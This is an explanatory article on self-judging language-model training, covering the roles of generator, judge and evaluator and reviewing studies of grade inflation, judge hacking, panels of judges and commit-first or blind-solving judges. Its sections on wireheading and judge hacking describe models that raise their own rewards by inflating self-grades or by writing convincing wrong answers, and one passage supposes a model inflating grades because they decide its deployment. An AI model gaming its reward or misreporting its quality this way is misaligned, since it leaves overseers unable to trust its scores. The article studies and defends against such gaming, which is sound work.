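# Generator, training-time judge and final evaluator in self-judging language model pipelines: how to keep the roles apart and when they may share weights

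## What are the three roles, and what does sharing weights mean?

A language model learns in two broad phases. During pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. During post-training, its developers adjust it to follow instructions and give good answers, which requires some signal about which answers are good. Collecting ratings from people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model rate the answers instead. In a self-judging pipeline, the rating model is the model being trained or a closely related one.

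A self-judging pipeline has three roles. The generator, also called the policy, writes candidate answers. The training-time judge scores them, and training uses the scores to adjust the generator's weights, the billions of numbers that make up its neural network. The final evaluator measures how good the generator has become.

| Role | What it receives | What it puts out | What its output changes |
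|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | A question or instruction | Candidate answers | Nothing by itself; the answers are material for scoring |
| Training-time judge | The question, one or more candidates, a grading instruction, sometimes a correct answer | A score, a verdict or a preference between candidates | The generator's weights |
| Final evaluator | Test questions and the generator's answers to them, with or without a correct answer | A measure of the generator's quality | What people believe about the generator and decide to do with it, but not its weights |

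The last column matters most because a judge and an evaluator can run on the same model, use the same grading prompt and produce the same kind of score. The difference is that the judge's scores are used to update the weights.

A role is a position in the pipeline, and weights are a set of parameters. One model can fill more than one role, for example by writing answers and also grading them. Several models can also fill one role together. In the multi-judge version of *EvoLM* (2026), a method that trains a model to write grading criteria, five small judges from four model families jointly set the reward.

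### One loop from start to finish

The best-known early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). At the time, developers usually trained a separate scoring model on human preferences and then froze it. The researchers worried that a frozen scorer would limit how much the generator could improve, so they used one model, Llama 2 70B, to both generate and score responses.

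1. The researchers collected seed data: 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, and 1,630 examples of grading. People had ranked the answers in the grading examples but had not written out any grades. An early version of the model therefore wrote the grades, and the researchers kept those that agreed with the human ranking. Fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen dataset) on both sets produced the first model, M1.
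2. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts.
3. M1 wrote four candidate answers to each prompt.
4. M1 then received each answer again, with a judging prompt. The prompt told it to add up to five points, roughly for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and to justify the total briefly. M1 did this three times per answer, and the researchers averaged the scores.
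5. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt became a preference pair. If they tied, the researchers dropped the prompt. This left 3,964 pairs.
6. Training on those pairs turned M1 into M2.
7. M2 went through the same steps as writer and judge, produced 6,942 pairs, and became M3, where the experiment stopped.

A judge's quality depends on its prompt as well as its weights. A baseline model that had seen no grading examples agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of answer pairs when given the additive prompt, but on only 26.6% when given a multiple-choice version of the five-point scale.

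A separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4, compared answers from successive versions on 256 test prompts. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie whenever the two orders gave different winners. M2 won 55.5% of its comparisons with M1 and lost 11.7%, while M3 won 47.7% against M2 and lost 12.5%. The researchers also compared each version with a baseline themselves, on 50 instructions and without knowing which model had written which answer, and their votes showed the same trend. Neither GPT-4's verdicts nor the human votes were used in training, so both served only as final evaluation. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, is harder to classify. It supplied no preference pairs, but it helped choose which weights were kept by comparing saved versions of the model every 200 steps to decide when to stop training.

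The improvement was probably real in large part, given the blind human votes, though these were few and came from the authors. The average answer more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and language-model graders are known to favour long answers. An evaluator outside the training loop can have the same weakness as the judge inside it. Yuan and colleagues wrote that they had not established whether the generator could learn to exploit its own judge.

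### How a verdict becomes an update

The update in step 6 used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised as a simpler alternative to training a separate reward model (a model that outputs a score). For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

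Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the current model assigns to an answer, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability under a fixed reference copy, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely training ties the model to the reference. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Nothing in DPO checks the label, so if the judge ranked the worse answer first, training pushes the model towards that answer.

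Each of the two terms inside the brackets also works as a score for an answer. A model trained this way therefore contains two judges, one that grades when prompted and one implicit in its probabilities. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the self-rewarding loop on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared the two. The judges disagreed on 48% to 52% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance, so even judges that share weights can disagree.

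Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, receives rewards for them, and becomes more likely to produce the well-rewarded ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The generator writes a group of answers to one question (64 in that work), a scorer gives each a reward $r_i$, and each answer's "advantage" is its distance from the group average in standard deviations:

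$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training (Lambert, 2026), describes the effect as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest. PPO, an older method, needs a second network of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead.

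In self-judging, a bonus that the judge adds equally to every answer in a group cancels out of this formula and does no harm, but mistakes that affect only some answers still distort the advantages. For example, if one of four answers is correct and the judge gives 1 point to it and to one wrong answer, and 0 to the other two, the average is 0.5 and both accepted answers get an advantage of +1. Training then reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one.

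### What a score can hide

A judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, depends heavily on what information it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the standard set-up as $v = \mathrm{LLM}(q, r, c)$, where the verdict $v$ depends on the question $q$, a reference answer $r$ and the candidate $c$. A reference-free judge isn't given $r$, so it has to know the answer already, work it out, or go by how plausible the candidate looks. The judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* was reference-free.

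Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured the difference an answer key makes on 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. They computed the correct results from a database of device records, and only 20.4% of the answers were right. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers with the answer key and 11.1% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-14B the rate rose from 10.3% to 45.7%, and for Qwen3-8B from 17.0% to 58.0%. Qwen3-14B had written all the answers, so it was judging its own work, but Qwen3-8B was more lenient still, which suggests that weak knowledge explains at least part of the problem. The task is hard for any judge without an answer key because many of the answers summarise dozens or hundreds of records, so the rates may not carry over to easier subjects.

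A related measure is the judge–truth gap: the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct according to an outside anchor, meaning a check that the loop cannot influence, such as a hidden answer key. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-p) \times \text{false-positive rate} - p \times \text{share of correct answers rejected}$$

Without the key, Qwen3-8B accepted 62.1% of the answers, a gap of almost 42 percentage points above the true figure. A small gap can also be misleading, so it should be reported with the false-positive rate. With retrieved passages from the literature instead of the key, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 20.8% of the answers, close to the true figure, but only because it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, and these errors happened to cancel out.

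All of these scores are proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for something harder to measure, in this case the real quality of an answer. Lambert calls the reward signal in this kind of training "at best a proxy objective". A proxy can work well for comparing ordinary answers but fail under training, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including features unrelated to quality. Experiments have produced judge hacking, in which a generator learns to raise its judge's score without a matching improvement in quality.

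Suppose that one model holds all three roles and confuses the median of a set of numbers with the mean. When asked for a median, it generates the mean. As the training-time judge, it marks that answer correct, so training makes such answers more common. As the final evaluator, it marks them correct again, and the reported score rises. The score would also rise if the model had learned to compute medians correctly, so a rising score doesn't show improvement when one model holds all three roles.

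### Degrees of sharing

Between one model in every role and three wholly unrelated models lie several intermediate arrangements. From closest to most distant:

| Degree of sharing | What generator and judge have in common | Does updating the generator change the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Live judge | All current weights | Yes, at every update |
| Frozen copy of the generator | All weights at the moment of copying | No |
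| Separate adapters on one base | A large frozen base, with a small set of added weights for each role | No |
| Common starting checkpoint | The saved weights from which both began their own fine-tuning | No |
| Same model family | Architecture and much of the pre-training data | No |
| Unrelated lineage | No known ancestor, and no training on each other's outputs | No |

The scale's only sharp break is between the live judge at the top and the judges below it, because only the live judge changes while the generator trains. The others stay fixed during the run, and the open question is how many of the generator's blind spots they had at the start.

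*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used a live judge. A small Gemma-4 model wrote eight arguments about each moral dilemma, then compared all 28 pairs, in both orders, using its current weights, so the judge changed along with the generator. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, the share of pairs on which the judge reached no stable preference rose from 33.5% before training to 47.3% after. On pairs where the judge had a stable preference both before and after training, the two versions agreed with the human raters equally often, about 82% of the time. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* falls between a live judge and a frozen copy, because its judge stayed fixed while it labelled a batch of pairs and took on the new weights in the next iteration.

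In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) compared the top two degrees on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They expected a "moving" judge to give less stable feedback than a "fixed" one, because its standards shift during training. The version with the fixed judge won 52.0% of comparisons with the original model, and the version with the moving judge won 51.3%. Neither result was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show which is better.

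Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) notes that switching the adapter off recovers the starting model, so keeping a frozen copy doesn't require memory for a second model. It also put two adapters on one base, one for the generator and one for the critic (the network that predicts expected reward in PPO), and found that a single adapter for both did worse. A judge has a different role from a critic, but the same engineering applies. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a current training system, has an experimental mode that trains several adapters over one base, each with its own data, reward and optimiser state. Two roles can therefore be trained separately while sharing nearly all their weights.

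Starting the generator and the judge from the same checkpoint is also common outside self-judging. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often start the reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the generator. In *DeepSeekMath*, both came from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

The bottom of the scale is less clear than the table suggests. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that a model producing training data can be related to the model evaluating the result: they are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to one family. Inheritance here includes training on the other model's outputs, so two models with different architectures, from different companies, can be related through their data. Most developers do not disclose that data, so "unrelated lineage" is usually an unchecked assumption.

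## What goes wrong when a model is rewarded by its own verdicts?

A model rewarded by its own verdicts can raise its reward in two ways without getting better at the task. In grade inflation, training rewards the grade itself, so the model learns to write higher grades. In judge hacking, grading is a separate step and training rewards only the answers, but the judge accepts some wrong answers and the generator learns to write more answers like those. Developers can stop grade inflation by changing what training rewards, but judge hacking is harder to stop because the flaw is in the judge.

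### When the grade itself earns the reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied the simplest version of the problem, in which a model writes an answer $y$ and then a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, which is used as its reward. They class this as wireheading, or gaining reward by controlling the measurement instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves and neglected food.

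Their argument that inflation pays best is short. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model can give itself a 1 at any time, and that honest work on the task earns at most $r_{task}$ on average, which is below 1 because the model makes mistakes. A reward that arrives one round later is worth $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. A model that always awards itself full marks collects

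$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

and no behaviour can earn more. A model that grades itself honestly once, and afterwards does whatever pays best, collects at most $r_{task} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$. Subtracting the second amount from the first leaves at least $1 - r_{task}$, which is positive whatever the value of $\gamma$.

The proof identifies the best strategy, but training might never reach it. A model that follows this strategy could still do the task well. The reward neither encourages nor discourages correct answers, since a grade of 1 earns the same on a correct answer as on nonsense.

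Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

- **Control:** the model only answers, and an outside measure of accuracy sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model answers and then grades itself, but the reward is still the outside measure.
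- **Selfgrade:** the prompts are the same as in Honest, but the model's grade is the reward.

Any difference between Honest and Selfgrade must therefore come from what the reward depends on, because the model grades itself in both.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition climbed to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. "Accuracy" here is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, so 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five was right. But both conditions used the same measure, and the lower score in Selfgrade suggests that the model had largely stopped summarising.

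Removing the incentive did not make self-grades accurate on summaries. In Honest, the average self-grade was still about 0.55 above the measured score, compared with 0.92 in Selfgrade. Some of that gap probably comes from a mismatch of scales, since a good summary can share few words with the reference. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, self-grades in Honest were close to the truth or a little too low.

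A model can also learn while inflating its grades. In Selfgrade, Mistral had an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while it inflated its grades. Inflation limits how much a model can learn, though, because Africa and Ting's training method compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards. Once nearly every grade is close to 1, the difference is close to 0, and the reward carries almost no information about which answers were better.

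The experiments used two fairly small models on three simple tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. The simple remedy is to keep the grade out of the rewarded output, as many self-judging pipelines already do. In their self-rewarding loop, for example, Yuan and colleagues used the grades only to select pairs of answers, then ran preference training on the answers alone. Though their experiments don't test this, Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a reward for doing so, if it understood that people use those grades to decide whether to deploy it.

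### When a separate judge accepts wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen3 model on its own verdicts using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems with whole-number answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. In a separate call, the same model scored each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer, and answers scoring at least 0.5 were accepted. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question and used DPO to make the accepted kind more likely. After training, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 separate test questions with the dataset's answer key, which was never used in the loop.

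Zhou deliberately kept the generator's accuracy low by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and requiring a short structured reply. This gave the judge many wrong answers to assess.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge accepted 71.6% of answers before training and 93.8% after it, on average over three runs. True accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy therefore grew from about 51 to about 74 percentage points. Training for five rounds instead of two gave similar results, with acceptance near 90% and no clear change in accuracy.

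Because the judge and generator shared weights, training might have made the judge more lenient. To test this, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training, on a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic. Starting with a strict judge didn't prevent this. The original 8-billion-parameter judge accepted only 44% of the wrong answers from before training but 93% of those from after it, the highest rate of the three sizes that Zhou tested in this way.

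Zhou ran a control that changed only the reward, replacing the judge's verdict with exact match against the correct answer. The gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. With the judge's verdict as the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the model with the judge's verdicts, not from DPO alone.

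The generator might have learned only the peculiarities of its own judge, in which case other models would catch the errors. Zhou tested this by giving the answers to four judges that had played no part in the training, and to a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all did. The table gives the results for one run. "Discrimination" is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so a judge that accepts both equally often scores zero.

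| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Discrimination, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 36.0 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Panel of three families | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31.1 → 8.6 |

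Every judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The panel did little better than Llama alone, and this run was the most favourable of the three. On average, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training.

A panel helps most when its members make independent mistakes. With independent mistakes, the three judges in the table would all have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers, which is the product of their separate rates, but the actual figure was 55%. Zhou explains this with a simple model. Each wrong answer has some degree of plausibility $s$, and judge $i$ accepts it with a probability $q_i(s)$ that never falls as $s$ rises. Then

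$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i q_i(s)\Big] \geq \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[q_i(s)\big]$$

The left side is the panel's false-positive rate, and the right side is what that rate would be if the judges made mistakes independently. Training raises $s$, which moves answers into the region where all the judges accept them. A majority vote has the same weakness, as does any rule under which an extra vote in favour can't hurt an answer. In this model, all the judges respond to a single kind of plausibility, which is surely too simple, but the model fits the data reasonably well. Of 255 answers that all three judges newly accepted after training, 117 had been accepted by none of them before.

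Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41% to 73%. A Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward also accepted more of them, up from 56% to 85%. Training against the Llama judge alone still left a gap of 40 points, so using a judge from another model family does not solve the problem by itself.

Hacking did not occur in every run. When Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B in both roles, probably because that judge accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

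All of these judges are small by current standards. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can read images as well as text, including recent proprietary models, but trained no generator against them. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rate at which judges rejected it by about 13 points on average, and text written to persuade lowered it no more than a plain justification did. The rate fell by about 20 points for open-source judges and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The weakness is common, but some strong judges resist it, at least when no generator has been trained against them.

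### How large the gap can become

Write $p$ for the generator's accuracy, $f$ for the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ for its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The formula for the judge–truth gap then becomes

$$\text{gap} = (1-p)f - pm$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. If the generator's accuracy is 0.20, the judge accepts $0.20 \times 0.95 = 0.19$ of the answers correctly and $0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$ wrongly, for a total of 0.91. The gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy is 0.71, close to what Zhou measured. If the generator's accuracy is 0.85, the same judge accepts about 0.94 of the answers, and the gap is only 0.09 because there are far fewer wrong answers to accept.

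Since $f$ cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed $1-p$. Zhou's other tests fit this limit. In one, the generator could reason step by step on a related set of maths problems, and its accuracy before training was 84%. After training, the gap was 9 points, even though the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model started at 89% and the gap was slightly negative. The gap can therefore be largest on tasks that the generator usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where developers most want it to improve.

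One can also run the formula backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which recovers the true accuracy from the acceptance rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{acceptance} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

This works if the error rates are right for the answers in question, but after training they may not be. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and 96.4% of correct ones. Using those rates in the formula with the later acceptance rate of 93.8% gives an estimated accuracy of 92%, but the real accuracy was 20%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that if a judge's error rates differ between two models, using one shared set of rates can bias the comparison between them. This also applies to comparing a model before and after training, so anyone tracking the gap has to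 measure the judge's errors again each time.

The correction may remain unreliable even with new measurements, because it divides by the judge's discrimination, which had fallen to 0.059 in the run shown in the table. At that level, an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate shifts the estimated accuracy by 17 points.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge had the ability to catch these errors. The same 4-billion-parameter model got about 93% of the problems right when it solved them without seeing a candidate answer. Zhou's explanation is that the candidate answer anchors the judge, which then assesses whether the answer looks right and does little independent work.

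Telling the judge to work independently did not remove the anchoring effect. The standard judging prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. Zhou then tried a stronger version with instructions to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if uncertain. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers with this prompt.

In commit-first judging, the judge must write down its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and it may accept the candidate only if the two match. With the candidate still in the prompt, the false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, and 97% of the judge's committed answers were correct. With a Llama-3.1-8B judge, the rate fell almost as much, to 0.035. Zhou also tested the strictest form, blind solving, in which the judge never sees the candidate and the verdict depends on whether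 the two answers match. On the full test set, blind solving accepted about 1% of wrong answers, both before and after training, and 97% of correct ones.

The reason it works is a simple limit, which Zhou calls the independence bound. Suppose that the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the candidate. To accept a wrong candidate, the judge must arrive at the same wrong answer by itself, and for that it must at least be wrong. So

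$$f \leq 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the generator got wrong. With $s = 0.93$, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.07. The measured rate of 0.012 is lower still because two wrong solutions to a maths problem rarely end in the same number.

The bound can also be used to test for anchoring. The recomputing judge's rate of 0.719 is about ten times the bound, so its supposedly independent solution must have depended on the candidate. Zhou estimates that at least 1.2 bits of information per question passed from the candidate into the judge's solution, assuming the judge solved and compared as instructed.

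An older result gives a reason to prefer blind solving. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a judge told to solve maths problems before grading them in many cases made exactly the same mistake as the answers it was shown. The paper's remedy was to generate the judge's answer in a separate call and then show it to the judge as a reference. Zhou's commit-first judge did well with the candidate in view, but a judge that can see an answer can copy it, and hiding the candidate prevents this.

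Some of the improvement may also come from having more room to reason. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and had to give its score before its explanation. In the Gemma experiment, the blind solver had 2,048 tokens and could reason first. A judge limited to 256 tokens might do badly even without an anchor. In practice, removing the anchor and giving the judge more room go together, because a judge needs room to work out a sensible answer before committing to it.

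Zhou also used blind solving as the training reward. Over three runs, blind solving accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same sample of questions rose from 0.65 to 0.89. The new reward prevented hacking but hardly changed the generator's accuracy at maths.

### Why a weak judge gains nothing

The bound is weaker when the judge can solve fewer of the problems itself. If the judge solves only 20% of them, the bound still allows a false-positive rate of up to 0.80.

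Zhou showed the effect on programming problems, this time with the generator's reasoning switched on. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge picked the one it rated highest, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. There was no training, but picking the judge's top-rated program from a larger pool also selects for programs the judge overrates. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap grew from 20 points with one program per problem to 59 points with 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

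Zhou then had judges of different sizes commit to their own solution before judging. The gap fell from 38 to 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter judge, but grew from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of the problems wrong. A wrong solution is an unreliable reference, and if it contains the same mistake as the candidate, it makes the candidate look better. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that, across models, how well a model answered questions was only weakly related to how well it judged other answers to them with ordinary step-by-step judging. The relation was much stronger when the model used its own answer as the reference.

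This matters for self-judging because Zhou's maths generator and judge had the same weights but very different abilities. The generator had to answer without reasoning and got 20% right, while the judge could solve 93%. In a loop where both reason equally well, the judge will tend to fail on the same questions as the generator. A model that confuses the median with the mean will commit to the mean, see that the candidate answer matches, and accept it. The bound still holds, but $s$ is close to zero on the questions that matter.

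Using a different model as the judge may not fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or share an architecture. The overlap in errors was also larger among more accurate models.

Commit-first judging is also limited to answers that a program can match exactly. Two correct proofs or two good summaries may have hardly a sentence in common. Even for programs, where Zhou had the judge compare approaches instead of matching answers, the smallest remaining gap was more than 20 points. On some open-ended tasks, giving the judge the relevant evidence helps more. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a mid-tier judge that could see the source behind a text did better than a frontier judge that couldn't. On news summaries, a judge without the source flagged 93%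 of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. The comparison covered only a narrow range of judges, so a much stronger one might do better.

### When the generator is free to reason

In Zhou's set-up, accuracy rose by only 3 points even when the reward came from the real answers, so there was little room for any reward to improve it. The flat accuracy when the model was rewarded by its own verdicts therefore doesn't show that a model can't learn from them.

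*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used the same kind of maths problem but let the generator write out full solutions. The live judge was given the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in a run that used the true answers. The starting model probably had much of the necessary skill already, and the judge's verdicts were good enough to bring it out.

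Rentschler and Roberts then kept training well past that point. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic and no longer related to the problems, repeating final answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, which agrees with Zhou's result for the panel. Stopping early avoids the problem, but someone has to check accuracy against correct answers to know when to stop.

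Giving the judge a small number of correct answers prevented most of the damage. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10% of the judge's prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and when they included it in only 1%, accuracy declined slightly.

The collapse also shows that a low limit on the gap isn't a reliable sign of safety, because the limit applies only at a given moment. At 90% accuracy the gap can't exceed 10 points, but if hacking drives accuracy down, the limit rises.

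### A task with no answer key

Many tasks have no hidden key to compare with, such as the one in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' moral-argument experiment. The live judge rewarded the argument it judged better in each pair, and the researchers hoped that a model that argues well would also judge well. The training material was 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*. Each dilemma set two duties against each other, and a logic solver confirmed that no action could satisfy both as the researchers had encoded them.

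Without an answer key, the researchers could not measure the judge–truth gap. They tested the model on other benchmarks instead and distinguished consistency from validity. A model is consistent if it gives the same verdict when the options swap places, and valid if its verdict holds up against the user's assumptions and agrees with a reference answer where there is one. A model that always sides with the person telling the story is consistent but not valid, because it gives the same verdict in either order, however badly that person behaved.

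| Measure | Property | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | Consistency | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | Validity | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing of the situation | Validity | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | Validity | 56.5% | 53.4% |

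Consistency improved a great deal, but none of the three measures of validity clearly did. The tendency to side with the narrator stayed about the same, and the other two measures got worse. The framing figures are somewhat uncertain because the model scored its own replies. Scoring with a larger frozen model, Gemma-4 31B, also showed an increase, but it flagged 54% of the original replies, compared with 5% for the smaller model, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

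Over training, the reward selected for a style that used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" and "although" less often. Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words despite a length penalty. The penalty compared each answer only with others in its group, so it couldn't restrain growth that all of them shared. At the outset, the judge agreed with human raters on 93% of the pairs where people had a strong preference, and its verdicts were stable. But the raters compared arguments that people had written, and nobody rated the arguments that the model wrote during training.

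After training, the model was more consistent in the role that training rewarded. It used the same weights as a judge, but in that role it reached a stable preference less often than before training.

The researchers ran each version of the training once and never trained against a fixed judge, so self-judging may not be the cause. Any reward for argument quality might produce the same style. They also found that the model could judge more consistently without training. Four worked examples in the prompt cut the share of order-dependent verdicts to 2.1%. With those examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of its replies.

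## Does a judge with different weights solve the problem?

Zhou, Rentschler and Roberts, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues all used a generator's own verdicts to reward it. One remedy is to use a different, frozen model as the judge. The generator then can't change its judge, and the two models should share fewer mistakes. When Zhou tried this with a Llama judge, a gap of 40 points remained, but that was one pairing with a fairly weak judge.

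### Frozen judges from three families

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested the remedy more broadly. Wang trained two small generators, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, the maths problems that Zhou used. They were paired with eight frozen judges in 12 combinations. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The generators could write out their working. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the final answer was right. The reward rose with the probability that the judge gave to "Yes" relative to "No". Each run used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps.

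The generators started with accuracies of 33% and 61% on 200 held-out problems. No pairing's accuracy, averaged over its runs, rose more than 4 points above its starting value at any point in training. In all 11 pairings where Wang logged acceptance, the judge accepted a growing share of these same answers. Accuracy collapsed with the weakest judges. With OLMo-2-1B as judge, the smaller generator's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept nearly every answer.

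The accepted wrong answers were mostly ordinary solutions with a slip or a bad set-up. In one, the generator had to add up the pictures that three children drew. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer.

Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward to check that the method could improve accuracy. The larger generator gained 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards explain its lack of progress. The smaller generator gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under some judges is weak evidence about those judges. The collapses are still informative because nothing like them happened with true rewards.

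The results look better when measured only on training samples. During training, a generator picks each next word at random according to its probabilities, and the accuracy of such samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang examined the larger generator after 50 steps with the Qwen2.5-3B judge. Its sampled accuracy on the held-out problems had risen by 23 points, but its accuracy when it always took the most probable next word had risen by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. The generator had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it already favoured. True rewards had the same effect early on, so the rise isn't a symptom of hacking.

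The three largest judges allow a comparison between families, all with the 0.5-billion-parameter generator. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training, then measured how far its resistance to wrong answers wore away:

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

Here $f_0$ is the judge's false-positive rate before training and $f$ is its false-positive rate late in training. The fooled fraction $h$ is 0 if the rate has not changed and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer.

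| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Fooled fraction | Generator's accuracy after 150 steps (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 21% |

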